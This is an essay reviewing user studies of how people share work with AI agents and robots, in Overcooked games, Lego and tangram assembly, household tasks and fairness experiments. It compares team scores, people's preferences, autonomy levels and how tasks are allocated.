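The researchers compared four fixed levels of autonomy. If the doorbell rings while the robot is sorting trash, the robot with no autonomy keeps sorting. With low autonomy it asks the person what to do, with moderate autonomy it suggests answering the door and waits for approval, and with high autonomy it answers the door and tells the person. A fifth robot switches between these levels. For example, it brings a label if it is confident which color the person needs, proposes one if it is fairly confident, and otherwise asks. The person can overrule any of the robots with a command.

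Fifty people took part, ten with each robot, and everyone played three eight-minute rounds. The ratings below use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot's autonomy | Average team score | Helpful | Contributed as much as me | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| High | 211 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

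Teams with the adaptive robot had the highest average score, and Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with it. However, none of the differences in team score were statistically significant, and the adaptive robot's lead over the high-autonomy robot was worth less than two books. Teams with either of these two robots accepted significantly more deliveries than teams with the other robots. People also rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, but only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was significant. They found it slightly less capable than the robots with low, moderate and high autonomy.

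In their comments, participants with the two least autonomous robots wished for more initiative, such as answering the door without a command. The low-autonomy robot's questions were a poor substitute, since people responded to only 27% of its messages. Many were too busy to notice them, and some were reluctant to switch from the keyboard to the mouse.

People were even less receptive when the robot suggested changes to their own work. The high-autonomy robot sent only such suggestions, and people answered 22 of 140. Some said the suggestions interrupted them or went against their plans, and others objected to being prompted to do what they were about to do anyway. Several wanted the robot to notice their habits and adapt to them instead. They seem to have wanted a partner that would do its own jobs and let them choose theirs. A Behavior Shaping player can also arrange this with two settings.

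People may want different amounts of control when mistakes are more serious than a wrong label. In *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues asked 103 people about imagined AI teammates that respond to cyberattacks and interviewed 22 of them. According to Salikutluk and colleagues' summary, people favored more AI autonomy when the risk was low and more human control when it was high.

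Players in the office game couldn't set the robot's autonomy themselves, so we don't know whether they would have preferred that to a robot that adjusted its own. They might not have used the option much. Salikutluk and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which people could choose how much autonomy to give software that switched their electricity tariff. Half raised its autonomy to a middle level, half left it at the lowest, and nobody chose full autonomy.

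## Overcooked comparisons in which the higher-scoring partner was preferred

When people play Overcooked with several learned agents, they usually prefer the highest-scoring one. An early example comes from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. The method trains several agents by self-play and saves copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then trains with all these copies as partners, so it has to score with beginners as well as experts. People scored more with this agent than with any of the alternatives, including an ordinary self-play agent, and strongly preferred it.

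Most later methods try to give the agent a wider range of training partners or a better idea of what its partner is doing. Four user studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such agents, and none reports that people preferred a lower-scoring partner to the top scorer.

### Four recent comparisons

The clearest result comes from Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They used a burrito kitchen in which each cook sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares around them, so the partner is often out of sight. Their agent, PIP, estimates where the partner is and what the partner will probably do next. They compared it with GAMMA, which trains with artificial partners produced by a generative model, and with GOAT, which picks out the artificial partners the agent handles worst.

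Each of 66 people played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each agent after its game and ranked all three at the end.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 356 | 370 | 476 |
| Ranked first | 15.2% | 12.1% | 72.7% |
| Predictability (1 to 7) | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Role complementarity (1 to 7) | 3.09 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
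| Overall (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

The agreement between score and preference in this study depends entirely on PIP, which was significantly ahead of both rivals on score, rank and every rating. GOAT scored slightly more than GAMMA but was rated lower in all six categories, and only eight people ranked it first, compared with ten for GAMMA. The researchers didn't test these differences between GOAT and GAMMA. The gap in score is smaller than the uncertainty in either average, and the six ratings aren't independent of one another.

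All three agents got their lowest rating on role complementarity, or how well the two players' jobs fitted together. Even PIP was rated only a little above the middle of the scale, so people may have thought it was the best of the three without being very happy with how it shared the work.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played with six agents in one of two kitchens. The new agent, CECP, had trained with many partners in many kitchens, but never in these two. Four of the other five agents had trained in the same kitchen where people played with them. CECP still had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The survey had no questions about workload or who contributed what.

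*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports more mixed results. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts its training partners into types. During a game, it predicts what each type would do next, gives more weight to the types whose predicted actions match the partner's, and plays the response it learned for the type with the most weight. In the study, 119 people played four-minute games with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained with the same pool of partners but without the sorting. They could earn a performance bonus of up to $3.

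Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the agent without the sorting. People also found the TALENTS teams more fluent and trusted TALENTS more than either of the other agents, but these differences were significant only over the agent without the sorting. The ratings may be too noisy to show a modest improvement over GAMMA. The survey also asked whether the partner had contributed equally and whether the player "had to carry the weight", but the reported test results cover only fluency and trust.

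In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) also asked about work balance. Ten people each played with an AI partner, and another twenty played in pairs with an AI as the third teammate. Everyone played in three kitchens with the researchers' own agent, IBTS, and with two others, GAMMA and MEP. MEP was trained with a deliberately varied pool of partners. IBTS scored significantly more than both other agents in only two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. One of the two was a single person and an AI in a long kitchen where soup needs a chain of steps. These teams averaged 251 points with IBTS, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA.

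People generally rated IBTS favorably on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance, but Sheng and Paleja report no significance tests for these ratings. They conclude only that the higher scores didn't make people think much less of the partner. Some of the work-balance statements are hard to interpret. Someone who agrees that "I was the most important member" may be proud, or may be complaining that the agent did too little.

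Of these studies, only the one with teams of three had people rate both a human teammate and an AI teammate after the same games. They trusted the human more. Both teammates shared the same team score, so the score can't explain the difference. The human may have played in a more familiar way, or people may trust a person more readily than a machine.

### Why score and preference agree here

The score differences are large in some of these studies. PIP's teams scored about 29% more than GOAT's and 34% more than GAMMA's, and Yang and colleagues showed the score on the screen throughout the game. Players could easily tell which partner was doing well, and a player who had just seen a good score may have rated the partner generously on everything else.

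Low-scoring Overcooked partners also do things that people dislike regardless of the score. An agent that stands in a narrow corridor reduces the number of soups the team delivers and annoys the person who can't get past. If it carries an onion back and forth without putting it down, the person can't predict its next move or plan around it. Training that removes these faults raises the score and makes the partner more pleasant, so we expect score and pleasantness to rise together among agents that still have such faults.

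The training partners may also help explain why score and preference agreed. For the human study, TALENTS was trained with a pool of partners that had strong likes and dislikes. A partner might gain 20 extra points for delivering a dish, or lose 30 for it. TALENTS gets no reward for letting its partner do a favorite job, but if a partner insists on delivering, TALENTS usually has to do something else to score well. It can therefore learn to leave people some role autonomy just by pursuing the score.

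CECP adapts in a way that people might like less. In one situation, it holds an onion and can choose between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it uses the nearer pot, where the soup will still need another onion, and relies on the partner to bring it. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the other pot, where its own onion completes the soup. This protects the score, but a person who noticed might feel that the agent had stopped relying on them.

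None of the agents offers people a different bargain, such as fewer soups in exchange for the job they want. Researchers do add other rewards during training, but mainly to help the agent score. Sheng and Paleja's agent, for example, earns a bonus when the game starts to resemble the play of better teams. The quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

where p(m) is how strongly the play resembles that of team m in a reference pool, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool has only two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the play resembles the better one with a probability of 0.3. Then Q is 0.55. If the agent's next moves raise the probability to 0.6, Q rises to 0.70 and the agent earns a bonus based on the gain of 0.15.

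"Better" here means only "higher-scoring", so the bonus would pull the agent just as strongly toward a high-scoring team in which one cook did nearly everything. The pool probably contains few such teams, because its members learned with an extra reward for actions that set up a teammate's next step. Sheng and Paleja warn that an agent that steers a team could pursue the task reward at the expense of what its users want.

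Two of the studies also kept agents from outpacing people, which removed a likely source of conflict. In the target-catching game, the least popular partner caught far more targets than the people it played with. The TALENTS researchers' version of Overcooked allows ten actions a second, but people typically manage three or four, so the researchers slowed their agents to match. Sheng and Paleja's game advanced only after every player had acted. These are sensible ways to make the game playable, but they make it less likely that a high-scoring partner leaves the person with nothing to do.

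The comparisons are therefore good evidence that people prefer a competent partner to a clumsy one, but they can't show which of two competent partners people would choose if the partners treated them differently. Participants would have had a wider choice if the comparisons had included the controllable partner or one from hidden-utility self-play, which trains an agent with partners that have their own goals.

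### What the score hides about who did the work

Consider four teams that each deliver six soups and earn 120 points. Each soup takes three onions and a plate.

| How the team works | Soups the person delivers | Useful hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does everything | 0 | 0 |
| Each cook makes three soups alone | 3 | 0 |
| The person passes onions and plates; the agent cooks and serves | 0 | 24 |
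| The agent passes onions and plates; the person cooks and serves | 6 | 24 |

To tell whether a person was idle, an experimenter needs to count both deliveries and hand-offs, because someone who delivered nothing may have supplied every ingredient, and someone who handed nothing over may have made half the soups. Preferably, the experimenter would also count each player's other jobs. Biswas and colleagues mention earlier studies that counted each cook's productive actions or the proportion of tasks that the person and the agent completed, and they developed the hand-off measure to add what those counts leave out.

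They describe each action by what must be true before it, its preconditions, and what it makes true, its effects. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

effects of the earlier action ⊆ preconditions of the later one

meaning that the first player brings about something the second player's action requires, such as an onion on the counter to pick up.

An interdependent pair counts as constructive, or a useful hand-off, if the object ends up where the task needs it, such as in a served soup, and is not passed in a loop. For example, if the agent picks up the person's onion and puts it back on the counter, and the person takes it again, there are two interdependent pairs but no useful hand-off, even if the onion later ends up in a soup.

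The table gives the averages from Biswas and colleagues' games with students. The agents are a Fictitious Co-Play agent, a hidden-utility self-play agent, MEP, and COLE, another agent trained with a pool of partners.

| Agent | Score, Counter Circuit | Useful hand-offs | Score, Forced Coordination | Useful hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 57 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 44 | 8.7 |
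| Hidden-utility self-play | 41 | 1.4 | 61 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 35 | 7.1 |

In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass everything to the other. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the average scores and hand-offs for all four agents work out to almost exactly four hand-offs per soup, one for each of the three onions and one for the plate. The strong correlation between hand-offs and score in that kitchen therefore exists mostly because every soup requires those hand-offs, whether or not the agent is a considerate partner.

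The Counter Circuit layout is more informative because people there can cook alone. Teams with COLE scored the most but made only about one useful hand-off for every two soups, while teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored the least and made nearly one per soup. But the Fictitious Co-Play agent failed to take up 98% of the hand-offs that students started. People preferred this kind of agent in 2021, but they may still mind being ignored, since the alternatives may have ignored them too.

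An ignored hand-off may also not bother the person, because the measure counts any onion left on a counter as an offer, and the player may only have wanted their hands free to fetch a plate. Biswas and colleagues compare hand-offs with scores but not with the students' opinions of the agents, so it is still unclear whether people want more hand-offs.

The researchers also tested the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter, which is half of a strategy that works well in this kitchen. COLE averaged 0.6 useful hand-offs with it, compared with 4.4 when both cooks followed the strategy. The Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-utility agents made none and scored nothing. Because the scripted cook's strategy was known, this test is better evidence than the students' games that the agents miss offers of help.

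Agents can learn to cooperate more if hand-offs earn a reward. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the number of useful hand-offs to the training reward for three of the methods. Hand-offs increased and the score stayed about the same. The rule against loops probably matters, because when Sheng and Paleja rewarded hand-offs directly, their agents sometimes passed things back and forth to collect the reward, and teams of three in the long kitchen averaged 48 points instead of 105.

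Who does what may also change during an experiment. If a person gradually took over the deliveries while the team score stayed level, neither an average over all the rounds nor a single questionnaire at the end would show the change. Delivery counts wouldn't show whether the person had wanted to take over, so it would help to ask people which job they prefer before they start and again halfway through.

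### Separating the score from the other wishes

An experimenter could find out how much people care about the score itself by changing only the points each soup earns. Two partners would run the same policy, but each soup would earn 20 points with one and 25 with the other. Any consistent preference for the 25-point partner would have to come from the points.

To test what else people want from a partner, researchers need agents that earn the same score in different ways. One version of an agent might leave the deliveries to the person and another might leave the onions, with the researchers adjusting both until their teams score about the same. A third version could earn more than either by doing most of the work itself. If people had seen the scores and their choice determined whom they played with next, choosing one of the first two over the third would mean giving up soups for a say in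 the work.

Such preferences may be much weaker than the preference for PIP. If 62% of people favored one of two partners, an experiment would need about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Several of the recent studies had fewer participants and split them between kitchens or team sizes.

Existing data could answer part of the question. Of Yang and colleagues' 66 participants, 18 ranked GAMMA or GOAT first. If most of the 18 scored higher with that partner than with PIP, wanting points could explain their choices. If most scored higher with PIP, they must have liked something else about the partner they chose, and their recorded games might show what it was.

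## Robots that share out assembly work: who decides

Players in Overcooked usually decide who does what as they play. In a factory, somebody often has to divide up the work beforehand, because workers share benches and some jobs can't start until others are finished. Software can now plan this in seconds. But a worker who gets a list of jobs from a robot loses role autonomy, and we might expect them to resent it.

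*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014; extended version 2015) found that participants were happiest when the robot assigned all the jobs. The researchers had predicted that people would be happiest choosing their own jobs and leaving the rest to the robot. In contrast, *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 14 participants preferred choosing their own jobs to having a system assign them.

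### Three ways to plan a Lego build

Gombolay and colleagues recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each worked with a wheeled robot, the PR2, and a human assistant played by one of the experimenters. The team had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching it (which included checking that no parts were missing) and building it, so there were 16 jobs in all. The robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, longer than most people needed.

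Several rules made the planning harder. Only one worker at a time could use each of the two fetching stations and two building stations. The team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and one particular kit had to be complete before anyone could fetch the next.

Everyone did the whole job three times, and the order of the versions varied from person to person:

- In the manual version, the person assigned all 16 jobs to the three workers by writing a list.
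- In the semi-autonomous version, the person picked their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- In the autonomous version, the robot assigned all the jobs.

In all three versions, the robot's scheduling program, Tercio, put the jobs in order and told each worker when to start the next one. So even the manual version gave people only half of role autonomy, because they could choose which part of the work to do but not when to do it.

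The researchers had timed each person on each kit in a practice round, and people could see everyone's expected times when they planned. The researchers told them to keep total planning and assembly time short.

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The person and the robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

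The robot's plan saved about a minute of assembly and almost five minutes of planning compared with the person's own plan. People planned each version only once, so they might have become faster with practice.

After each round, people rated their agreement with 21 statements about the robot and the team. At the end, they rated how much they would want to work with the robot again under each of the three arrangements. Robot control came first, shared control second and manual control last, and all the differences were significant. (The researchers had expected shared control to come first, though the paper is inconsistent about which of the other two they expected to come last.)

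Participants didn't rate shared control above robot control on any of the statements they scored after each round, either. The 2014 analysis found robot control significantly ahead on only two statements, about satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. The 2015 analysis of the same 24 people puts it ahead on seven, including one about whether they would choose this robot again for the same job. Both analyses report p-values rather than average ratings for these statements, so we can't tell how large the preference was.

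Not everyone agreed. One person who preferred the manual version wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Another said they wanted to pick their own jobs because some were more fun, "even if it might slightly increase completion time."

### Why people gave up the decision

Teams took about two minutes longer under shared control than under robot control. People didn't prefer shared control, which suggests they valued choosing their jobs no more than saving those two minutes and the trouble of planning. This counts against the idea that people want as much say over their work as they can get, and a designer can't assume that giving workers more authority will make them happier.

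But the result doesn't show that people dislike choosing, because choosing in this experiment also meant extra work and a slower team. The manual version was particularly demanding, and one person called it "a headache". Three workers can fetch each of the eight kits and two can build each of them, so there are 3⁸ × 2⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to assign the jobs, before considering their order. To find out whether people want the choice itself, an experimenter would have to offer it without the extra work and delay.

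People may also have preferred robot control partly because the co-leader was a robot. Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with another group of people and a human co-leader in the robot's place. The co-leader only fetched, at the robot's slow pace, and pretended to plan while Tercio did the real planning. With this co-leader, it made much less difference who assigned the jobs. Ratings differed significantly on only two statements, again those about the team's performance and speed. A robot that plans for the whole team may seem more valuable than one that only fetches boxes slowly, whereas people already assume that a human colleague can plan.

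When people chose their own jobs alongside the robot, they took on 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. The researchers suggest this was due to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. That explanation is doubtful because people could see the measured times. They may have wanted to do a larger share of the work, or they may not have trusted a slow robot with more of it. With the human co-leader, people who chose only their own jobs took about 11% less work than the scheduler would have given them, which fits distrust of the robot better than a wish to do more.

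All these ratings are stated preferences. Nobody had to work another shift under the arrangement they said they liked, and the session lasted only 90 minutes. The participants were students and young professionals who had no reason to fear that a robot would take their job. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022) describes a study with 25 actual workers, who liked allocating the tasks themselves and felt more in control and more competent when they did.

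### Losing track of the team

Handing over the plan also has a drawback that the first study didn't measure. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) used the same Lego job to test situational awareness, or knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. Twenty people each worked under one of the three arrangements. They studied the schedule for three minutes, then started work. After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped them without warning and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next.

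The researchers counted every job that a person wrongly named and every job they missed, so answering "kit B" when the assistant was building kit A counted as two mistakes. When asked what everyone was doing at that moment, people made an average of 2.13 mistakes if the robot had assigned all the jobs, 0.67 under shared control, and 1.00 if they had assigned the jobs themselves. When asked about everything the team had done so far, they made 7.88 mistakes under robot control and 3.38 under manual control.

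These groups had only six to eight people each, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but it makes sense that people remember a plan better if they made it. Remembering the plan matters most when something goes wrong. If the robot breaks down, a person who doesn't know who has which kit will find it harder to reorganize the work. Giving people an efficient schedule can also make their partners less predictable to them, even though the schedule is fixed and they have read it.

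### Preferred tasks and too little to do

A robot that keeps control of the schedule can still take people's wishes into account. In the 2017 paper's second experiment, the robot first asked 18 people whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 said build. Each person then worked three schedules. One gave them at most one job of the kind they disliked, another ignored their answer, and the third gave them at most one job of the kind they liked. The researchers picked schedules that took the team about equally long, so nobody had to give up a preferred job to keep the team fast.

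At the end, people said they would rather work with a robot that followed their preference than with one that didn't know it, and they least wanted to work with one that went against it. This is unsurprising, because the questions described what the robot had done with their preference.

More surprisingly, in the ratings they gave after each round, people tended to score the robot and the team higher when they had been given more work. The correlation was positive for 16 of the 21 statements, though significant for only four, with r around 0.3. The schedule that went against people's preference gave them the most work, an average of 448 seconds, compared with 373 seconds for the schedule that followed it. The assistant built quickly, so the most efficient plans gave the assistant most of the building. As a result, a person who insisted on building often had less to do, while one who fetched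 could stay busy.

A third experiment, again with 18 people, separated the effects of job preference and workload. The researchers gave each person four schedules, combining either preferred or disliked jobs with either a high or a low workload. The team's total time again stayed about the same.

According to the paper's table, people gave significantly better ratings on 12 statements when they had more to do, and on 10 when they had preferred jobs. (The text reverses these two numbers.) Gombolay and colleagues warn that giving people more of the work they like may do more harm than good if it leaves them idle. That is a reasonable reading, but the reported tests compare high and low levels of workload and preference separately. A scheduler would have to choose between giving someone a short list of preferred jobs and a long list of disliked ones, and the tests don't compare those two options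 directly.

The experiment also did not test overload. A "high" workload was only the median amount of work that Tercio gave the person by default, and a "low" workload was half of that. The researchers suspect that an extremely high workload could be worse than a low one, and that people in tiring jobs might welcome some idle time.

People agreed most strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible when they themselves were busy with jobs they liked, although the team took about the same time with every schedule. So people judge a team's efficiency partly by how they spend their own time. Nobody was told the times in either study, so when people in the first study correctly said the team was faster under robot control, they may have been reacting to something else, such as not having to stop and plan.

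### A robot that works around the person

Merlo and colleagues gave people their choice in a different way. The person picks up whatever they like, and the robot chooses its own next job to fit, without planning the person's work.

They had to assemble two flat figures, a person and a tree, from 14 colored pieces. A robot arm worked on the opposite side of the table. Each figure had two pieces that had to go down first, and every other piece had to touch one already in place. Either partner could handle any piece.

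Whenever the robot is ready for a new job, the program gives every piece a cost by multiplying several numbers:

cost = history × constraints × spoken preference × distance

- History is 1 for a piece that nobody has placed and 0 for one that is done. If the person has put a piece in the wrong place, it is 0.001.
- Constraints is 0 if the robot can't place the piece yet, or if doing so could get in the way of what the person is handling. Otherwise it is 1.
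- Spoken preference is 0.01 if the person has asked the robot to place the piece, 100 if the person wants to place it, and 1 if they haven't said. A language model, GPT-5.1, works this out from what the person says.
- Distance is 1 for the piece nearest the person's hand, and smaller for pieces farther away.

The robot takes the piece with the lowest cost above zero. A cost of exactly zero rules a piece out.

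In an invented example, four pieces are left, and the person has said, "You do the head and I'll do the leg." The foot has to wait until the leg is in place. The head is 40 cm from the person's hand, the arm 80 cm, the leg 20 cm and the foot 50 cm. The distance term for a piece is the distance to the nearest piece divided by the distance to that piece, so for the arm it is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.

| Piece | History | Constraints | Spoken preference | Distance | Cost |
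|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Arm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leg | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Foot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The robot places the head. Without the request, it would have taken the arm, the hardest available piece for the person to reach. If the person now puts the arm in the wrong place, the arm's cost drops to 0.00025 with the other terms unchanged, and the robot corrects the placement before doing anything else.

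Because the terms are multiplied, nobody has to decide how many centimeters a spoken request is worth. A request outweighs any ordinary difference in distance. But the robot can still take a leg the person has claimed, because the leg's cost is high, not zero. It will do so if the leg is the only piece it can place and the person isn't already handling it. A designer who wanted to protect the person's choice completely would use a zero there and accept that the robot might have to wait.

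### What people did with a free choice

The 14 participants, students and staff at an Italian research institute, assembled the figures twice. In one round they were free to choose the pieces, but had to give the robot at least one spoken instruction before they started. In the other, a screen assigned pieces to both partners. The assignments favored pieces close to the person and always gave each partner seven. Some researchers use an equal split like this as a standard of fairness.

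People placed 8.7 pieces on average when they could choose freely, compared with 7 when pieces were assigned. No two people who chose freely placed the same pieces in the same order, whereas the assigned rounds were almost identical from person to person. Twelve people preferred to choose, one had no preference, and one preferred the assignments, saying that the robot seemed to have a strategy and could be trusted.

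When people could choose, they felt less forced into particular actions, found the robot's next move easier to predict, and reported less frustration. The other five parts of the workload questionnaire showed no significant difference, so choosing doesn't seem to have been a burden. In the version where they couldn't choose, only about three in ten could say what the assignments were based on.

People may have placed more pieces because they wanted to do more, or simply because they were quicker than the robot. In the assigned version, the robot set the pace and a person who finished early had to wait, whereas in the free version they could go straight on to the next piece. Free choice pleased people and also improved the team's performance, since the team finished sooner and people spent less time idle.

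Only the free version let people give the robot instructions, so it is hard to say how much of the preference was for choice. Of the 12 people who preferred the free version, three mentioned speed and at least four mentioned directing the robot. Overcooked players with a controllable partner also wanted to direct it. A third version, in which people chose their own pieces but couldn't talk to the robot, would have separated the wish to choose their own part from the wish to direct the robot.

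In an earlier test with one expert user, a camera tracked the hand and the pieces, and software recognized what the person had done. With 14 pieces, the tracking became too slow, so an experimenter watched the table and told the system which pieces the person had placed. As a result, the robot almost never misread the participants. Like the results for the agent in the target-catching game that received the person's clicks, these results show what people think of a considerate partner with very good information. A robot without this help would sometimes reach for the piece the person was about to take.

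### A robot that asks, and can take no for an answer

Merlo and colleagues' robot could do every job itself. Household robots often can't, so they have to ask for help, and the person may not feel like giving it. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a robot that takes the person's willingness to help into account when it divides up the work.

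For each remaining step, its planner compares two costs:

cost if the robot does it = robot's expected time

cost if the person does it = α × person's expected time ÷ p

The robot's expected time includes time it is likely to waste on failed attempts. The human-effort factor, α, is the weight given to a second of the person's time relative to a second of the robot's. It was 10 in the trials with people. A language model estimates p, the probability that the person will agree to help, from the conversation so far. The planner adds up the expected time and effort for all the remaining steps and picks the division of work with the lowest total among those that meet the person's requests.

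Suppose a step would take the person 20 seconds and the robot 400, because the robot often fails at it. If the robot estimates an 80% chance that the person will agree, asking counts as 10 × 20 ÷ 0.8 = 250, which is less than 400, so the robot asks. If the person refuses and the estimate falls to 40%, asking counts as 500, and the robot tries the step itself.

A refusal doesn't always settle the matter, because the robot can't do some steps. In one trial, it asked a person to cut open a package, and the person told it to fetch the scissors and do the cutting itself. The robot said it could fetch the scissors but couldn't cut, and the person agreed to that split. People initially accepted 55% of its requests, and 86% after negotiation. The robot was good at finding an arrangement, but a robot that is good at changing people's minds could also wear down someone who doesn't want to help. In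 these trials, the task ended if a person refused a second time to do a step that the robot couldn't do.

Eighteen people each did one household job, such as assembling a toy car or packing a gift, twice. They sat on a couch and could do their own work in between. They worked once with MICoBot and once with a robot whose jobs a language model assigned directly, without MICoBot's estimates of what the robot could do.

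| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps done by the person | 41% | 18% |
| Person's working time | 94 seconds | 23 seconds |
| People who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

Most people preferred the robot that made them do more of the work. The obvious reason is that the other robot usually failed, often by attempting steps it couldn't do, so this is another case of people preferring the more effective partner rather than evidence that they enjoyed the extra work. It's also unclear how much the estimate of willingness contributed. In Yu and colleagues' simulated trials, the success rate was 64% with the estimate and 63% without it, though the simulated person did slightly more of the work without it.

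The factor α also builds in the assumption that people want to work less. With α at 10, the planner heavily penalizes every second the person works. That is sensible for someone on a couch with something else to do, but the people in the Lego experiments gave better ratings when they had more to do. A planner like this would have left them idle whenever the robot could do the work. A person who would enjoy decorating the gift has to say so, because the formula measures effort only in time and doesn't account for whether someone likes a job.

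### Planning a schedule or choosing the next job

People had to do very different things to exercise their choice in the Lego and tangram studies, which may explain why the results look contradictory. In the Lego study, they had to commit to a full list of jobs before anyone started, taking into account deadlines, shared stations and two other workers. A poor choice could hold up the whole team, and nobody could take it back. In the tangram study, they only had to reach for a piece, and the robot adjusted to each choice as it came.

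The number of workers to plan for can't be the whole explanation, because people chose only their own jobs in the semi-autonomous version of the Lego study and still rated that version below full robot control. They did have to choose all their jobs in advance from a list of times, though, which took almost two minutes. Gombolay and colleagues never tested the version closest to Merlo and colleagues', in which a person finishes one kit, picks the next and leaves the scheduler to rearrange everything else.

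A simpler possible explanation is that people cared only about getting the job done. In every one of these comparisons, they preferred the arrangement that was faster or more reliable. The Lego team was fastest when the robot decided, and the tangram team was fastest when the person did.

van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, came closest to ruling this out. Twenty people filled boards with colored tiles together with a two-armed robot, and every board took 90 seconds however quickly they worked. Either the person or the robot led, which meant starting each pair of tiles and choosing where it went. When the person led, they reported lower mental and physical demand, less time pressure, less effort and less frustration. So a small amount of choice over the next action can make work feel easier even when it doesn't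 end any sooner. The tasks weren't quite identical, though. The leading person matched tiles to colors printed on the board, while the following person had to match the robot's. People also placed tiles slightly faster when they led, and the study measured workload, not which version people preferred.

van Dijk and colleagues read the earlier results in a similar way: people seem willing to give up autonomy if they get a large enough reduction in demands in return. If so, a scheduler should take over the hard part of planning and leave people the easy part of choosing. Schmidbauer (2022), in *Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots*, describes one way to do this, in which the worker picks from several workable allocations instead of receiving the single fastest one. Some of the Lego participants suggested another. They wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let people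 override it when they were bored or had too much to do.

Experimenters could also use the Lego task to test how much people value choosing their own work. In some rounds, people would follow Tercio's full schedule. In others, they would pick each kit as they went, and Tercio would plan around them. The experimenters would add short delays to the faster version until both took equally long. If most people then chose to pick their own kits for a final round, speed couldn't be the reason. The experimenters could then slow that version down, a minute at a time, to see when people went back to Tercio's schedule.

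## Fair shares of work and turns in human-robot teams

People can find a division of work unfair even when it gets the job done quickly. Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, studied what makes people think a robot does its fair share. Thirty participants each worked with a robot to sort items from a table into bins. The job combined math problems, which suited the robot, with moving objects, which suited the person.

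Each participant worked with four versions of the robot. Two did math and also moved objects as fast as they could, although they were slow at it. The other two concentrated on the math. The versions also differed in timing. Two responded to the person's actions, and two solved a problem every two seconds regardless of what the person did.

People's fairness ratings were 27% higher when the robot took on the job it was slow at. Chang and colleagues conclude that visible effort matters more than how the work is divided. But a robot that moves objects as well as solving problems does more of the work, so people may just have liked having less to do. A better test would compare two robots that move the same number of objects, one working steadily and the other finishing quickly and then waiting.

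The extra effort didn't have to slow the team down. The robot that solved math problems at its own pace while moving objects balanced fairness and efficiency best, since moving objects took no time away from the math. A robot that had to stop one job to do the other might well seem fairer but finish later.

### Three standards of fairness

Participants had different ideas of what was fair. Some thought that each partner should do what it was good at, and others that both should get the same mix of jobs. Chang and colleagues propose three standards:

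- Equality of workload: both partners do the same number of subtasks, whatever these are.
- Equality of capability: both do the same number of subtasks that they are good at.
- Equality of task type: the partners split each kind of subtask evenly.

In an invented example, a robot and a person have eight math problems to solve and four objects to move. The robot is good at math and the person is good at moving objects.

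| Division | Robot | Person | Subtasks (robot, person) | Subtasks they are good at (robot, person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal workload | 6 problems | 2 problems, 4 objects | 6, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Equal capability | 4 problems | 4 problems, 4 objects | 4, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Equal task type | 4 problems, 2 objects | 4 problems, 2 objects | 6, 6 | 4, 2 |

Splitting every kind of subtask evenly also makes the workloads equal, but no split here makes both the workloads and the capabilities equal. For equal capability, the robot must solve as many problems as the person moves objects. Each object the robot moves leaves one fewer for the person, so the robot must also solve one fewer problem. Equal capability therefore always gives the robot four subtasks and the person eight.

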